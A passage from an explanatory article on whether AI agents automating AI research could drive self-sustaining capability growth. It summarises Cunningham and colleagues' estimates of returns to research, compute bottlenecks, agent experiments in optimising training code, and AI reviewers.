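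The return to research is the ratio λ/β, which they put at about 1. They measure ability on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index and efficiency on a natural logarithmic scale. One unit of efficiency, a factor of about 2.7, adds roughly 6.5 points to the index, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They have almost no direct evidence on the middle term, so they calculated the value it would need, which is 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort per index point.

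Each doubling of efficiency raises ability by 4.5 points. If each point increases research effort by 15%, the more capable models roughly double that effort, which is just enough to produce the next doubling in the same time. Doublings come faster if a point adds more than 15% and more slowly if it adds less.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual value by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025 when coding agents had no clear benefit, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers had reported that a recent Claude model made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, well below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate was too high. At 9%, with λ and β both at 1, each doubling would take about a third longer than the one before.

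The later estimate of a 12-fold gain doesn't clearly change this conclusion. Spread over 16 points, the gain would be 17% per point, which is above the threshold. But the internal model those employees used is probably much more than 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Over 25 points, the gain would be only 10% per point. Productivity at individual tasks also overstates the gain in total research effort, which depends on compute as well as labor.

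The 15% threshold is very uncertain. It assumes that efficiency grows threefold a year. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho estimated in 2026, and research effort grows threefold, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, below the estimated 9%. With Patel and Han's estimate of 1.6-fold growth for small models, the threshold rises to 36%. The tenfold figure may not belong in this calculation, since part of it could come from distillation and research effort may have grown faster recently. Cunningham and colleagues call their calibration very rough and expect each point of ability to become more valuable for research as models improve.

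METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has nearly doubled in speed doesn't show that the acceleration is self-sustaining. Anthropic was still adding chips throughout that year, and self-sustaining acceleration would have to continue without additional chips.

The calculation also assumes that better algorithms help at any scale, whereas Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest past gains grew with compute. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case, in which ability C depends on efficiency A and training compute T as follows:

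C = min(A, T) · T

If A and T are both 100, ability is 10,000. If automated researchers then raise A to 1,000 while training compute (T) stays at 100, ability remains at 10,000, because the new algorithms don't help at that scale. If training compute then doubles, ability quadruples to 40,000. In this case, a burst of automated research would raise ability only as fast as developers could add chips, and shortages of memory and money could slow them down.

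Cunningham and colleagues point out that developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because their compute kept growing and they had little reason to look for others. If compute stopped growing, people and AI systems might look for methods that make better use of small training runs. The Slowrun results give this some support, since researchers learned to do more with a fixed supply of text, although this took much more compute.

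### Refinements and radical ideas

AI systems are best suited to research where a program can score the result. An agent can change a line of training code, measure how long the run takes and keep the change if it helps. METR tested this on training a small language model. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agent found improvements cheaply at first, but its progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending, while people kept finding improvements at roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agent's results come from a single run.

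Some refinements also have a hard limit. If code already uses half of a chip's available speed, improving it can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts. AI would rapidly improve the parts of training that are easy to test, and progress would then slow until somebody improved the rest.

In Yin and Wang's model, a radical idea replaces every component of a solution at once. Kirgis and colleagues' agents instead made many local corrections and never started again. Abandoning a week's work for an untested alternative takes judgment, and some evidence suggests that AI judgment is improving. When Anthropic compared single research decisions by Claude with those of its own researchers, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models released in 2025. The test did not cover whole projects.

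A reliable AI reviewer could speed this up, because developers could use its verdicts as the reward in reinforcement learning. The AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment noticed many of the same flaws as the human experts. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

Automated research might narrow the search further. Ten thousand copies of one model were trained on the same text and may tend toward the same approaches, so they could try fewer distinct ideas than a hundred research groups working on different ones. Developers would have to add variety deliberately, for example by using several different models or assigning approaches at random.

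Whether automated research can produce the abilities AI still lacks depends partly on how easy it is to test proposed solutions. Benchmarks such as Slowrun already make it easy to test how well a system learns from little text, so agents can work on that problem continuously. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow search of this kind could find a highly sample-efficient algorithm with much broader uses. Continual learning is harder to test. To find out whether a system keeps its old skills after a year in a job, researchers have to wait a year or invent a shorter test that predicts the result.
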